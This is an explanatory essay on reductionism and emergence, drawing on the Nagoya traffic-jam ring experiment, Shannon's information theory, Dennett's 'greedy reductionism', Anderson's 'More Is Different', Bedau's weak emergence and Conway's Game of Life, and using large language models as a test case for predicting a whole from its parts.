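# Greedy reductionism and emergence: can complex systems, including large AI models, be predicted from their components?

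## What does it mean to predict a whole from its parts?

Reductionism is the view that a thing's parts, and the way they interact, explain the thing. A reductionist expects the behaviour of a gas to follow from what its molecules do, and the behaviour of an economy from what its people and firms do. Few scientists deny this outright, but they disagree about how much follows from it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted reductionism but called it "greedy" when it skips the levels of explanation between the parts and the whole. Others ask whether even a complete account of the parts would let anyone predict what the whole will do. Philosophers asked this about chemistry, life and minds long before computers existed. The question now also comes up about large AI models, because their developers design the training procedure but have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

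A traffic jam is a good example because everyone knows its parts. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues had students drive identical small Toyotas around a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya, each aiming for 30 km/h. The road was flat and had no bottleneck. Traffic flowed with 25 cars, but with 30, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars formed and travelled backward around the ring at about 20 km/h. The cluster moved backward, although no car did, because cars kept leaving the front while others joined the back. The jam therefore outlasted any particular set of cars in it.

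### Consisting of, explaining, predicting

One can claim that that jam consists only of cars and drivers, that what they do explains it, or that someone who knew them could have predicted that it would form. These are three different claims, but people move from one to the next without noticing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) sorts the philosophical positions along similar lines. Ontological reduction is the claim that a living system is nothing but molecules and their interactions, which most philosophers and biologists now accept in some form. Epistemic reduction is the claim that knowledge about the higher level reduces to knowledge about the lower one, which is still disputed. Methodological reduction is the advice to study everything at the lowest possible level, which critics say leads researchers to overlook features that only appear at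 higher levels. None of these straightforwardly entails another. For example, you can believe that an organism is all molecules and still doubt that molecular biology will ever explain its behaviour.

Prediction requires more than explanation. The jam is easy to explain afterwards: one driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and on a crowded ring the slowdown grows as it passes back. But the jam was only partly predictable, depending on which fact about it you want to know. Since the 1990s, physicists had built models of traffic in which smooth flow becomes unstable above a critical density of cars, and these models correctly predicted that a jam would appear on a crowded ring with no obstruction. The team then used the ring to estimate the critical density at between 25 and 28 cars. That estimate can't be used to predict which driver will stop first, or in which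 minute.

It is also possible to predict a whole without explaining it or using its parts. Someone who had watched the cars on the ring all day could forecast that 34 of them would jam while knowing nothing about braking.

### Parts alone and parts together

A single Toyota on the ring will circle at 30 km/h until it runs out of fuel. Studying that car alone for a year would not reveal a traffic jam. Does that show that the parts don't determine the whole?

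Whether a whole can be predicted from its parts depends on whether "the parts" means the parts in isolation. Take a whole R(A, B, C), where A, B and C are the components and R is their arrangement. In a 1925 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the philosopher C. D. Broad held that some such wholes have properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" arranged differently. Traffic meets the first half of that condition, since you can't learn about jams from one car alone, but it seems to fail the second. You could learn how a driver responds to the car in front by watching two cars, and a traffic model can use a rule of that kind to produce a jam among thirty.

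The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *Emergent Properties*, objects from the reductionist side that sane reductionists do not deny that things interact, and spend much of their time studying the interactions. If only the properties of separate parts count, then many things are "emergent", including the pressure of a gas, and the label is unremarkable. The claim becomes significant when someone says that a property of the whole does not follow from the parts *and* their relations.

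The ring experiment also shows how much interactions matter when the parts stay the same. The cars and the ring were the same on both days, but on the first day, when the team ran as many as 40 cars, the variation in speed did not grow with crowding as it did on the second. Tadaki and colleagues attribute this to extremely cautious driving. They are probably right, in which case a different way of following the car ahead changed how the traffic behaved as a whole. They kept only the warm-up runs from the first day for the main analysis, so the threshold of 25 to 28 cars rests on one day of crowded driving and on a judgement about which data to trust.

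The parts of some wholes interact in simple, predictable ways. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts a car with a bureaucracy. Engineers design each part of a car to do a known job, so you can replace a failed part with an identical one. You can't do that so easily with a bureaucracy. A car's parts more or less explain how it behaves, but explaining how thirty cars move around a ring also requires an account of how the drivers respond to one another.

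### In principle and in practice

To predict which of the thirty drivers would stop first, you would need to know each driver's reaction time, where they were looking, and how hard they were pressing the pedal. Nobody can collect all of that. Is this only a practical limit, or would it remain even for a forecaster with unlimited instruments and effort?

A prediction is impossible *in practice* if better measurement, more computing or more time would make it possible, and impossible *in principle* if none of them would help. Writers on emergence often show that a prediction is impossible in practice, then go on as if they had shown that it is impossible in principle. CSET avoids this by saying in a footnote that emergence makes it very difficult to predict the whole from the parts, which need not mean impossible. Philosophers draw a related distinction between weak emergence, where the behaviour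 follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulation, and strong emergence, where it does not follow even in principle.

### Long descriptions and short ones

The *microstate* of the ring is the complete state of all its parts: where each of the thirty cars is, how fast it is going and what its driver is about to do. A *macrostate*, such as "thirty cars, one jam", is a summary that an enormous number of microstates share. *Coarse-graining* means grouping microstates together and keeping only what the members of each group have in common.

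A single system can be coarse-grained in many ways. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, rank the usual descriptions of a gas or fluid by how much detail they keep. The coarsest gives totals and averages for the whole system. A finer one gives densities that vary from place to place, and a still finer one counts molecules by position and momentum. The coarse descriptions are useful because we can make predictions from them alone. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of fluid dynamics, in which a flow is predicted from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without reference to molecules. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics for the same reason.

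A good grouping of microstates must be informative as well as predictable. If you lump them all into a single macrostate, you will always predict tomorrow's macrostate correctly but learn nothing about the system. Shalizi and Moore propose that the observer chooses what to measure, but the system's dynamics determine whether the current measurements predict their own future as well as their entire history could. If yesterday's readings still improve the forecast once you have today's, the description lacks a variable. Pressure, volume and temperature pass this test for an ideal gas near equilibrium.

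The number of cars on the ring is not enough to predict whether traffic will jam. In the sessions with 28 to 30 cars, Tadaki and colleagues found both free and jammed flow at the same density, so a forecaster should also check whether a jam has already formed.

A poor coarse-graining can hide what you are looking for. The team measured flow roughly as highway authorities do, by counting the cars that pass fixed points. In two sessions the cars in the jam stopped or almost stopped, and the counts looked much like those for free-flowing traffic, because a stopped car doesn't pass the counter. The laser scanner, which tracked every car, showed the jam clearly.

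### Measuring what a clue is worth

Information theory puts a number on how far a piece of evidence helps a prediction. The starting point is *entropy*, the uncertainty about an outcome, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit. For a fair coin the two probabilities are ½ and ½, and the formula gives exactly 1 bit. Ten tosses give 10 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads gives 0, since you know the result before the toss.

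Now suppose a friend sees how the fair coin landed and signals the result to you. *Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains once you have the signal. If the friend never errs, it is 0 bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which the signal reduces your uncertainty, or the original entropy minus the conditional entropy. Here it is 1 bit.

Mutual information is especially useful for imperfect clues, because a success rate can overstate how much they help you predict. Shannon worked through a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred. It carries about 0.919 bits of information rather than 0.99, and 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain, because you do not know which signals are wrong. If a friend signals at random without looking, half of the signals will be right, as they would be if you tossed a coin, but the mutual information is zero and the full bit of uncertainty remains.

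Shannon also proved that, on average, a clue never increases uncertainty, so learning more about the parts cannot make an ideal forecaster worse off. It may not help, though, and how much it helps depends on the question. Judging by the evidence from the ring, knowing that there are only 20 or 25 cars leaves almost no uncertainty about whether they will jam. Knowing that there are 28 leaves some uncertainty, which would be a full bit if free and jammed flow were then equally likely.

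These quantities measure how much the evidence would determine for a forecaster with unlimited computing power, so they don't reflect how hard the forecast is to compute. Shannon's example is a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output has zero entropy because nothing in it is left to chance, and in theory anyone could build a second machine that produces the same digits. Shannon adds that this may be impractical, in which case one may choose to treat the digits as random. So the conditional entropy of a whole, given its parts and their rules, can be zero even when nobody can make the forecast.

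### Language models as a test case

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It uses billions or trillions of numbers, called *parameters*, to calculate the probability of each possible next token from the text so far. The parameters start out random. *Training* runs an enormous amount of text through the program and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct next token more probable. No programmer enters the fact that apples grow on trees, as CSET notes, but trained models learn it. The *loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next token. It generally falls with more parameters, more text and more *computing power*, or compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used in training. A *random seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting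 parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models. A *benchmark* is a standard set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

A large language model is an unusually clean test of whether a whole can be predicted from its parts. Nobody can list the position of every molecule in a glass of water, or look inside the heads of the 52 students who took turns driving in Nagoya. But a model's developer can read every parameter, copy the whole set, change one number and run the model again. The parameters, the program and the input text determine the probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Yet this complete list of parts is not enough to tell the developer what the model can do. CSET describes it as billions or trillions of random-seeming numbers. The model's behavior seems much like the digits of π, in that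 it is already determined but you mostly have to run the computation to find out what it is.

That describes a finished model. Developers and governments often want an answer before anyone has spent the money on training, when there are no trained parameters to examine. At that point they know only the planned size of the model and how much text and compute will be used to train it. Forecasting from these plans is a separate problem from forecasting from the finished parameters, and solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other.

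The word "emergence" has two meanings that are easily confused. In philosophy and complexity science, it concerns how a whole relates to its parts. In the literature on language models, it usually means that an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, often with the suggestion that the ability appeared suddenly and that nobody could have extrapolated it. A property can be emergent in the older sense without appearing suddenly. Fluids are the standard example, and Krakauer and colleagues say explicitly that emergence does not require abrupt change. From here on, "emergent ability" has only the language-model meaning, and "weak" and "strong" emergence have only the philosophical one.

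Even within the older meaning, writers disagree about whether language models qualify. CSET thinks they obviously do, because people design only a neural network's simple structure and training algorithm, which makes all of its abilities emergent. Krakauer and colleagues think that very few of the features people cite have much to do with emergence in any technical sense. They and CSET disagree mostly over definitions. CSET counts a system as emergent when its parts make the whole hard to foresee, and concedes that it is then hard to name a system that *isn't*. Krakauer and colleagues ask for a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour, which is far more useful to find. They also warn against applying lessons too quickly from physics, where order arises among vast numbers of near-identical parts that follow simple rules. Training a language model instead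 adjusts its parameters one by one, in response to text that is already full of structure. They argue that a claim of emergence in such a system has to describe both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it, so a jump in a benchmark score would not be enough.

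## What is greedy reductionism, and when is the charge fair?

The phrase "greedy reductionism" comes from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett, 1995), a book that defends reductionism. Dennett argues that natural selection, which has no mind or foresight, produced everything in the living world that looks designed, including human minds. Many people use "reductionist" as an insult for such views, and Dennett wanted to work out who deserves it.

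### Bland and preposterous readings

Dennett first complains that the charge of "reductionism" is too vague to answer, because the word has both a bland and a preposterous reading. On the bland reading, the sciences fit together. Societies consist of people, people are mammals, mammals consist of molecules, and molecules obey physics, so the Justices of the US Supreme Court are subject to gravity just as an avalanche is. He thinks no sane scientist denies this and everybody should be a reductionist in this sense. On the preposterous reading, a reductionist wants to abandon the vocabulary of the higher-level sciences and use only the terms of the lower ones. Dennett invents a title for this kind of scholarship, "A Comparison of Keats and Shelley from the Molecular Point of View", and thinks that probably nobody is a reductionist in this sense.

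People had been trying to name the bad kind of reductionism for decades. Critics in the 1930s wrote of "nothing-but-ism", after the formula "X is nothing but Y", and by the 1950s this had become "nothing-buttery". John Pfeiffer used that word in *The Human Brain* (1955) about the remark that the brain is nothing but a machine, which people tended to make in a tone that closed the discussion. The brain researcher Donald MacKay popularized the term in the 1970s. It is apt because the error lies in the words "nothing but". A traffic jam consists of cars and drivers, but someone who says it is *nothing but* cars and drivers also suggests there is nothing further to describe, and will miss the jam's backward movement.

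Two scientists whom Dennett admired had already made a similar distinction in their own terms. The biologist Richard Dawkins separated "hierarchical" reductionism from "precipice" reductionism. Debunking Denialism's *Naive Philosophical "Criticism" of Reductionism in Science* quotes his 1986 account of the hierarchical kind, in which you explain a car by its carburettor and other large parts, then the carburettor by smaller parts, and so on down to particles. A precipice reductionist would try to explain the car directly by its quarks. The physicist Steven Weinberg, in a 1992 chapter called "Two Cheers for Reductionism", endorsed a "compromising" reductionism and rejected an "uncompromising" one. Dennett endorses his own version without reservation.

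Dawkins added that the bad reductionist exists only in the imagination of critics, and Debunking Denialism extends this to greedy reductionists, calling them non-existent. Dennett can't have meant that, since he names one. He agrees that the preposterous reductionist is a fiction, but his greedy reductionist is a real scientist who expects a real mechanism to explain too much.

### Skyhooks and cranes

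Dennett defines greed with a metaphor about lifting. He says that design takes work and that a shark contains more design than an amoeba. If the amount of design is represented as height, a theory of evolution has to explain what lifted life from the first self-copying molecules to sharks, and from there to people.

One possible answer is a *skyhook*. The word seems to have started as an airmen's joke. In the earliest use the *Oxford English Dictionary* records, from 1915, a pilot ordered to stay aloft for another hour replies that his machine has no skyhooks. Dennett uses the word for any "mind-first" force or process, an exception to the rule that all design ultimately results from mindless mechanism. A god who stepped in to design the eye would be a skyhook.

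Dennett defines a *crane* as a subprocess or special feature of the design process that speeds up natural selection locally and is itself a product of natural selection. A small crane can help put up a bigger one, as on a building site.

His first example is sex. Sexual species can explore possible designs much faster than asexual ones, but sex can't have evolved for that reason, because natural selection can't favor a trait for benefits that arrive only in the distant future. Sex also had a large immediate disadvantage, since a sexual parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring. Some short-term benefit must have outweighed this, and biologists had several competing proposals for what it was. A crane can therefore speed up evolution a great deal even though it arose for some other reason.

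James Mark Baldwin and two others described the Baldwin effect in the 1890s. To see how it works, suppose the animals in a population are born with differently wired brains, and only one wiring gives an animal a valuable skill. Any other wiring is useless, however close it comes. The few animals with the good wiring will rarely find mates that share it, so their offspring tend to lose it. If you plot fitness as height, the good wiring is a single spike on flat ground, with no slope for selection to follow.

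Now suppose every animal can rewire itself a little by trial and error during its life, and keeps the good wiring if it finds it. An animal born close to the good wiring will probably find it in time to benefit, while one born far away probably won't. The animals born close therefore leave more descendants, which turns the pole into a hill. Over many generations, selection favours animals born closer to the skill their ancestors had to learn. The Baldwin effect differs from Lamarckism, the discredited theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, because no animal passes on what it learned. Cautious biologists often avoided the idea anyway because the two sound alike.

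Baldwin had hoped to give Mind a leading role in evolution, but the mechanism he found works with any creature that can recognise success and stop searching. Dennett thinks it is typical for people to look for a skyhook and discover a crane.

Dennett says that good reductionists think everything can be explained without skyhooks, while greedy reductionists think it can all be explained without cranes. In their hurry to connect everything to the foundations, greedy reductionists skip whole layers of theory.

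### What the charge requires

Dennett says we should condemn the haste to skip levels only when it leads to "falsification of the phenomena". You can correctly explain the pressure of a gas directly from its molecules, because they aren't organised into any intermediate structure that affects the answer. If you try to explain why a car won't start directly from its molecules, you will miss the carburettor. Anyone who accuses an explanation of greedy reductionism therefore has to name the level it skips and say what it gets wrong as a result.

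Dennett's definition of a crane also doesn't require prediction. The crane has to be the "predictable (or retrospectively explicable)" product of the basic process, so it is enough to explain afterwards how selection could have produced sex, even if no observer of the early Earth could have foreseen it. A theory could therefore meet Dennett's standard in full while forecasting almost nothing.

Evolution may be such a theory. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life ran again from the beginning with different accidents, the living world would look very different. Dennett objected that Gould offered no evidence for this, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees in *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*. But she points out that Darwin's theory as it stood could not be used to predict under what conditions complexity will increase, or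 how long it will take to go from one level of complexity to the next.

Mitchell's main objection is that Dennett uses "skyhook" unfairly. He accuses Gould of searching for skyhooks, but Gould's point was that accidents and the constraints of bodily development matter alongside selection, and accidents are as mindless as selection. Dennett makes a similar accusation against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who doubted that natural selection explains language. Mitchell notes that one can doubt this and still think *some* mechanism explains it. She is right by Dennett's own definition, under which a skyhook has to put mind first. Dennett quotes Chomsky's suggestion that language might reflect physical laws acting on a brain of a certain complexity. That may be a poor explanation, since it doesn't say which laws or how they act, but a missing mechanism doesn't make it a skyhook.

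### Skinner's nice try

Dennett's example of a greedy reductionist is the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner studied operant conditioning, in which an animal tries various actions and repeats the ones that bring a reward. For example, a pigeon that gets food for pecking a disc will peck it more often. Dennett (1995), in *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, a later part of the same book, treats this process as another case of natural selection, with actions in place of organisms and rewards in place of survival. Skinner claimed that operant conditioning could account for all learning and all mentality, in people as well as pigeons.

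Conditioning is real, and it even counts as one of Dennett's cranes, because learning by reward drives the Baldwin effect. His phrase "without cranes" is therefore a little too strong for his own example, Skinner, who wanted to explain everything by conditioning alone.

But an animal's behaviour need not be a simple function of the rewards it has had. Dennett credits the mathematician Alan Turing with seeing that a machine built from simple parts can have internal states that make it respond to the same input in indefinitely many ways. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to put such structure into brains before any individual pigeon began to learn. A theory based only on the pigeon's own history omits this structure and goes wrong wherever it matters. The charge against Skinner therefore meets Dennett's condition, because he skipped levels and misdescribed minds as a result.

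Skinner would have rejected the label, since he described his own view as anti-reductionist. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* and other books, he accepted that mental and neurological states exist but held that behaviour could be explained without either. He was not trying to reduce psychology to brain cells, so he had a point in the everyday sense of "reductionist". Dennett's charge still holds because it concerns missing mechanisms, not the size of the parts. An explanation at the level of the whole animal can therefore still be greedy.

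The argument between Skinner and his critics went badly because each side misunderstood the other. When critics said that thinking was far more complicated than conditioning, Skinner and his followers took them for dualists who wanted to keep the mind out of science. The best critics only wanted more mechanisms (Dennett's "cranes") in the explanation. Dennett thinks the critics should have said "Nice try", without sarcasm, and then explained what was missing. Psychologists learned a lot from the half-century of experiments that Skinner's theory provoked.

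Dennett goes further and says it makes sense to err on the greedy side. Researchers who start with a simple model find out how much it can explain, but if they start with a complex one, they may never learn that a simple one would have worked. Mendel's genetics was too simple, and so was the logical neuron that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943, but later researchers developed artificial neural networks from that neuron. Dennett also counts early AI as a greedy failure. Its programmers tried to build minds out of explicit symbols and rules, and their repeated failures convinced psychologists of how complicated the mind is.

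The accusation should therefore be aimed at people who keep claiming that conditioning explains everything when the evidence shows otherwise, and who treat everyone who brings such evidence as a believer in ghosts. Proposing the idea in the first place is hardly a fault.

Some people dislike cranes for a different reason. At a debate Dennett hosted at Tufts University in 1978, Chomsky conceded that the mind might be hundreds or thousands of improvised gadgets, but said this would be a shame, because psychology would then not be "interesting". He wanted either a few deep laws, as in physics, or no laws at all. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarked from the audience that psychology might turn out to be like engineering. Chomsky's preference for a certain kind of theory is understandable, but it isn't evidence about how brains work. Anyone who shares it will be tempted to skip levels of explanation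 that look too messy to matter.

### "Emergence" as a non-explanation

Dennett wrote that zealous misrepresentation is wrong "in either direction". A greedy reductionist claims to have explained the whole when the explanation has a gap. Someone can also give the gap a name and treat the name as the explanation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, complained in his August 2007 essay "The Futility of Emergence" that many people had told him intelligence is an emergent phenomenon as if that explained it. He argued that you learn nothing from this about how intelligence works or what an intelligent system will do. He did not object to saying that one thing "arises from" another, provided that a specific model comes with it. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity gives the equations.

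A comment under *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism*, a 2025 Language Log post about Dennett, is a good example of what he had in mind. The commenter says that evolution, AI and the free market are chaotic systems that lead to emergent patterns, that emergence is completely unpredictable, and that therefore no one can predict what AI will do. The commenter cites no facts about AI. The premise that emergence is completely unpredictable is also false in most senses of the word "emergence", since physicists' models predicted the traffic jam in Nagoya.

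People were still disputing Yudkowsky's essay in 2025. *Emergent Behavior (Emergence)*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, lists a 2017 post called "The Reality of Emergence" and a 2025 post by Brown, who says in its title that Yudkowsky got things wrong. In that post, *Emergence Spirals*, Brown (2025) argues that calling something emergent helps us recognise a pattern we have seen elsewhere. Eyes have evolved independently more than twenty times, from different cells, and we would miss what they have in common if we described only the cells. That is a good argument against skipping the level of whole eyes, but it doesn't make "emergence" an explanation, because the survival value of sight explains the similarity.

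Brown also offers a new definition, in which friction upsets a stable system until it settles into a new equilibrium that can support a further layer. One commenter seems right to reply that a criticism still stands if you answer it by inventing a different concept with the same name.

The better defence came from other comments under Brown's post. One commenter wrote that distinguishing weak from strong emergence would have saved a lot of trouble. If you call the jam on the Nagoya ring weakly emergent, you deny that one broken-down car caused it and direct the investigator to study how drivers follow one another. Calling it strongly emergent means denying that such a study could ever be enough to explain the jam. Both claims are useful, but they have opposite implications, so a speaker who doesn't say which sense is meant tells you very little.

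Another commenter observed that "it's reducible" explains nothing either. This is fair, since neither "emergent" nor "reducible" describes how the drivers follow one another. It is also awkward for anyone who uses Yudkowsky's essay against only one side.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

The claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" is a good test case for both charges, because its defenders often sound like greedy reductionists and its critics often respond by appealing to "emergence".

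Much of the claim is true. Next-token prediction is a model's first training task, and the finished product still writes its answers one token at a time. In *not just anything*, ashterhaider relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's point that a base model, which has had only that first training, just continues the text and doesn't act as an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training on example answers and on human judgements of its replies. Piper's critics respond that this only adds layers on top of a machine that still runs on next-token prediction, which is correct as a description of how the machine produces text.

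Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, accepts the description "next-token predictor" but argues that it confuses levels. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is carrying the one, and isn't thinking about reproduction even indirectly. Similarly, the training task tells us what shaped the network but not what the network computes. Even predicting where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task, involves computation that no one would have expected from the phrase "next-token predictor". Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude does this by tracking its position along a curve in a six-dimensional space.

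Alexander admits that this analogy is slightly off, because reproduction corresponds better to an AI company's goal of profit. Next-token prediction is closer to predictive coding, a theory on which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If that theory turned out to be wrong, Alexander could no longer claim that humans are predictors too, but his more important point would still hold, that a process can select for one thing and produce a mechanism that works by doing another.

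So the phrase skips at least one level, the procedures that a network has learned to predict well. By Dennett's test, whether that is a fault depends on what the speaker concludes. Someone might say that a model writes one token at a time, so a long answer takes more computing than a short one. They might also say that a base model was trained to continue text, so it may well reply to a question with more questions. Both explanations are good without the skipped level. But that level matters if they say that the model only predicts tokens and therefore can't be doing arithmetic. One way to predict what comes after "three plus three is", and after every other sum, is to add, and we can't determine whether a given model does so from its training task alone.

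AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* extends this to medicine. A doctor who writes up a case only has to record what happened to the patient, but a program that has to predict the next line of the notes would do better with a theory of the disease. The post argues that as predictions get more accurate, the network ends up encoding a model of the world. This shows that training rewards such a model wherever it improves the predictions, but finding out whether a particular network has one, and how good it is, requires testing the network or looking inside it.

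People who call a model "just a next-token predictor" have a fair point when they are objecting to the leap from fluent conversation to understanding or consciousness. A system trained on human writing will tend to produce sentences that sound as if it understands them, whether or not it does, so its fluency is weak evidence of understanding and weaker evidence of consciousness. Alexander's argument counters a bad reason for denying that a model thinks, but it doesn't give a reason to believe that the model does. He also accepts that a system's strengths and weaknesses depend partly on the prediction task that trained it, which is a sensible version of their claim.

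Appealing to emergence is a weaker reply to greedy reductionism than it seems. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, replies that calling you "just" a collection of atoms is accurate but useless as a description. This is a good answer to the claim that a thing is nothing but its parts. The essay then appeals to emergence and usefully defines it, following the physicist Sean Carroll. On this definition, a higher-level theory has its own vocabulary and rules, and is compatible with the lower-level theory and in principle derivable from it. But the essay offers no higher-level theory of language models. It says that interesting capabilities emerge from next-token prediction, but not which ones or how.

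A critic could accept all of that and still expect the next model to fail at long multiplication, while an enthusiast could agree that the model predicts tokens and expect it to succeed. Describing the model's behavior as "just" token prediction or as "emergent" doesn't settle which of them is right.

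## If the laws of the parts are known, does the behaviour of the whole follow?

Dennett objected to explanations that skip the levels between the parts and the whole. More than twenty years earlier, the physicist Philip Anderson had asked whether anyone could work up through those levels from the laws of physics alone. In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson fully accepted reductionism. He thought that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, and that physicists already knew those laws pretty well. But he rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knows the laws can work out everything else from them.

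The physicist Victor Weisskopf distinguished "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, from "extensive" research, which uses them to explain things. Anderson was annoyed to hear a leader in materials science quote this distinction to his own colleagues and urge them to accept that their field had few or no fundamental problems left. Anderson replied that you can arrange the sciences in a rough ladder, from particle physics through chemistry and biology to the social sciences, in which the things each science studies obey the laws of the science below. But he argued that each step up the ladder takes new concepts and as much creativity as the last, so chemistry isn't just applied physics, and psychology isn't just applied biology.

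### Broken symmetry

Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms that chemists draw as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, so the molecule should have an electric dipole moment, meaning a negative end and a positive end. This puzzled Anderson as a student because his nuclear physics professor was proving that nothing has an electric dipole moment.

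The professor was right about states that do not change over time. The laws that govern the molecule treat a pyramid and its mirror image alike, so a pyramid pointing up has the same energy as one pointing down. In quantum mechanics the nitrogen can tunnel through the triangle of hydrogens, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A molecule that starts as an upward pyramid therefore does not remain one. The only unchanging state is an equal mixture of both pyramids, in which the two dipole moments cancel. Anderson's general rule is that an unchanging state must have the same symmetry as the laws.

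The pyramid inverts more slowly if you replace the nitrogen with phosphorus, which is heavier. If you also replace the hydrogens with fluorine, it inverts so slowly that nobody had observed it at a measurable rate, although theory said it would happen eventually. Anderson says a sugar molecule, which has about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. Living things make only one of the two forms. A chemist who synthesises sugar gets equal amounts of both on average, as you would expect from symmetrical laws, but each molecule is one or the other. Physicists say such a molecule *breaks* the symmetry, although it violates no law.

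Crystals do this on a larger scale. The laws are the same at every point in space, but a crystal has atoms at some points and not at others. Some crystals also have a dipole moment. The opposite moment would have exactly the same energy, but the crystal is so large that its moment would not flip on its own within the age of the universe.

So you can't predict from the laws alone which form of sugar a plant will make. You also need to know something about the history of life. This is a mild limit, since any reductionist would agree that you need a starting state as well as laws.

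Anderson's more interesting point is that a physicist needs further ideas to get from the laws of the parts to the behaviour of the whole. He challenges the reader to start from quantum mechanics and predict how ammonia inverts without using the idea of a pyramid-shaped molecule, even though no unchanging state of the molecule has that shape. Similarly, nuclear physicists thought for years that the nucleus was a featureless round ball, until they realised that it could be shaped like an American football or a plate. They needed no new fundamental law for this, but deriving it from the laws they had would have been extremely hard.

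He also gives a mathematical reason. Three or ten particles whirling around each other have no exact shape. Strictly speaking, sharp shapes and sharp changes of state exist only in the limit of infinitely many particles. He concludes that someone with only the laws and a computer would have to do "two impossible things", solving a problem with infinitely many bodies and then applying the answer to a finite system. This conclusion seems too strong. You need the infinite limit to define a phase transition rigorously, but finitely many atoms do form crystals, and a big enough simulation could show them doing so.

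Anderson's best evidence is the history of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists took thirty years to explain this behaviour after they had every fundamental law they needed. Since they eventually succeeded, the case shows that constructing the behaviour of the whole from those laws is very hard, not that it is impossible in principle. Anderson himself calls such construction "all but impossible".

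Working down from the whole to its parts is much easier and often useful. Anderson thought Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered the effect named after him, which physicists use in sensitive instruments, if no one had first explained superconductivity in terms of broken symmetry. But he criticised molecular biologists who wanted to reduce everything about people, from the common cold to the religious instinct, to "only" chemistry, an ambition that fits Dennett's term "greedy". Anderson thought there were more levels of organisation between DNA and human behaviour than between DNA and quantum physics.

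### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more exact criterion than "all but impossible" in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system S made of small parts, with a rule D that governs how each part's state changes, usually in response to nearby parts. He calls a macrostate of S weakly emergent exactly when it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation".

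If nothing enters the system and its rule, D, is deterministic, the only external condition is the starting state. Otherwise, the external conditions also include any outside input and the outcome of every chance event. To simulate the system, you apply D to the starting state, then to each resulting state, until you see whether the macrostate occurs.

Many calculations have a shortcut. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, you could do 999 additions, or you could use the formula n(n + 1)/2 and get 500,500 at once. The total is therefore not weakly emergent. When there is no shortcut, predicting twice as far ahead takes roughly twice as much work.

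In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force in nature, and could calculate the entire future. Bedau says that even this intellect would have to use simulation to derive a weakly emergent macrostate. It could run the simulation much faster than we can, but it couldn't find a shortcut that doesn't exist, just as no mathematician can find the largest whole number. Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, not on how clever or well informed anyone is.

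She could still make the forecast if her simulation runs faster than the system itself, and Bedau accepts that she could be completely certain of it. Here he differs from older emergentists such as Broad.

### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway invented. It has no players. The board is a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All the cells update at once, by the same rule:

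- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

You can work out the future of some patterns in your head. In a two-by-two block of live cells, each cell has three live neighbours and survives. No dead cell nearby has more than two, so none comes alive and the block never changes. In a row of three live cells, the two end cells die, the middle one survives, and new cells come alive above and below it. The pattern alternates between a row and a column forever.

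The *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape at each step. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell away along a diagonal. The rule contains nothing about movement and no cell moves, but the glider travels across the board, much as the jam travelled around the ring in Nagoya.

The R pentomino also has five cells, arranged roughly like a letter r. According to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*, all other connected shapes of fewer than six cells settle down within 10 steps, but this one kept going when Conway tried it in 1969. OEIS's *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life* lists the number of live cells at each step. The sequence begins 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18, 11 and has no obvious formula.

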